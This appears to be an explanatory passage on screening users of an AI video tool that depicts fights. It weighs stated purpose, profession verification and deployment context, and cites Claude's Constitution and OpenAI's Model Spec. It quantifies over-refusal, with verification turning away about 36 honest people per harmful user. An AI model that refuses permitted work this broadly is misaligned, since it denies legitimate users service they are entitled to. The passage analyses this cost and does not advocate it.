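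Limiting use by product or verified profession provides stronger evidence. Suppose a company checks 1,000 customers, and 30 per cent of the 980 honest ones pass, along with 1 of the 20 who have a harmful purpose. About 0.3 per cent of those who pass then have a harmful purpose. However, the company would also turn away 686 honest people, many of them amateurs with no employer to vouch for them, to exclude 19 harmful users, or about 36 honest people for each harmful one. Verifying who someone is also doesn't show why they want a particular clip, so a verified stunt coordinator could still misuse the tool.

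The product in which a request is made can supply context that the request itself lacks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists limited knowledge of the context of deployment among the main reasons why a model might be unsafe or insufficiently helpful. A labeller can reasonably assume that a fight is for a film if the tool is sold only to film studios, but not if it is a public chatbot. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to facilitate severe harms, such as acts of violence, in every deployment. A film studio's account would therefore not make it acceptable to help someone carry out an attack, which is different from depicting a stage fight.

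These measures work better together. A public service could accept a stated purpose for mild or obviously fictional fights, publish realistic ones only if they show a visible sign of staging, and reserve realistic fights without such a sign for verified customers. The label should still record the stated purpose and list the user as its source. He and colleagues similarly have their model mark each fact as observed, asserted or unknown. If a studio later supplies a contract, a labeller can update the source without changing the rest of the label.

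For a robot, what the camera shows should override anything the user says about who is in the room.
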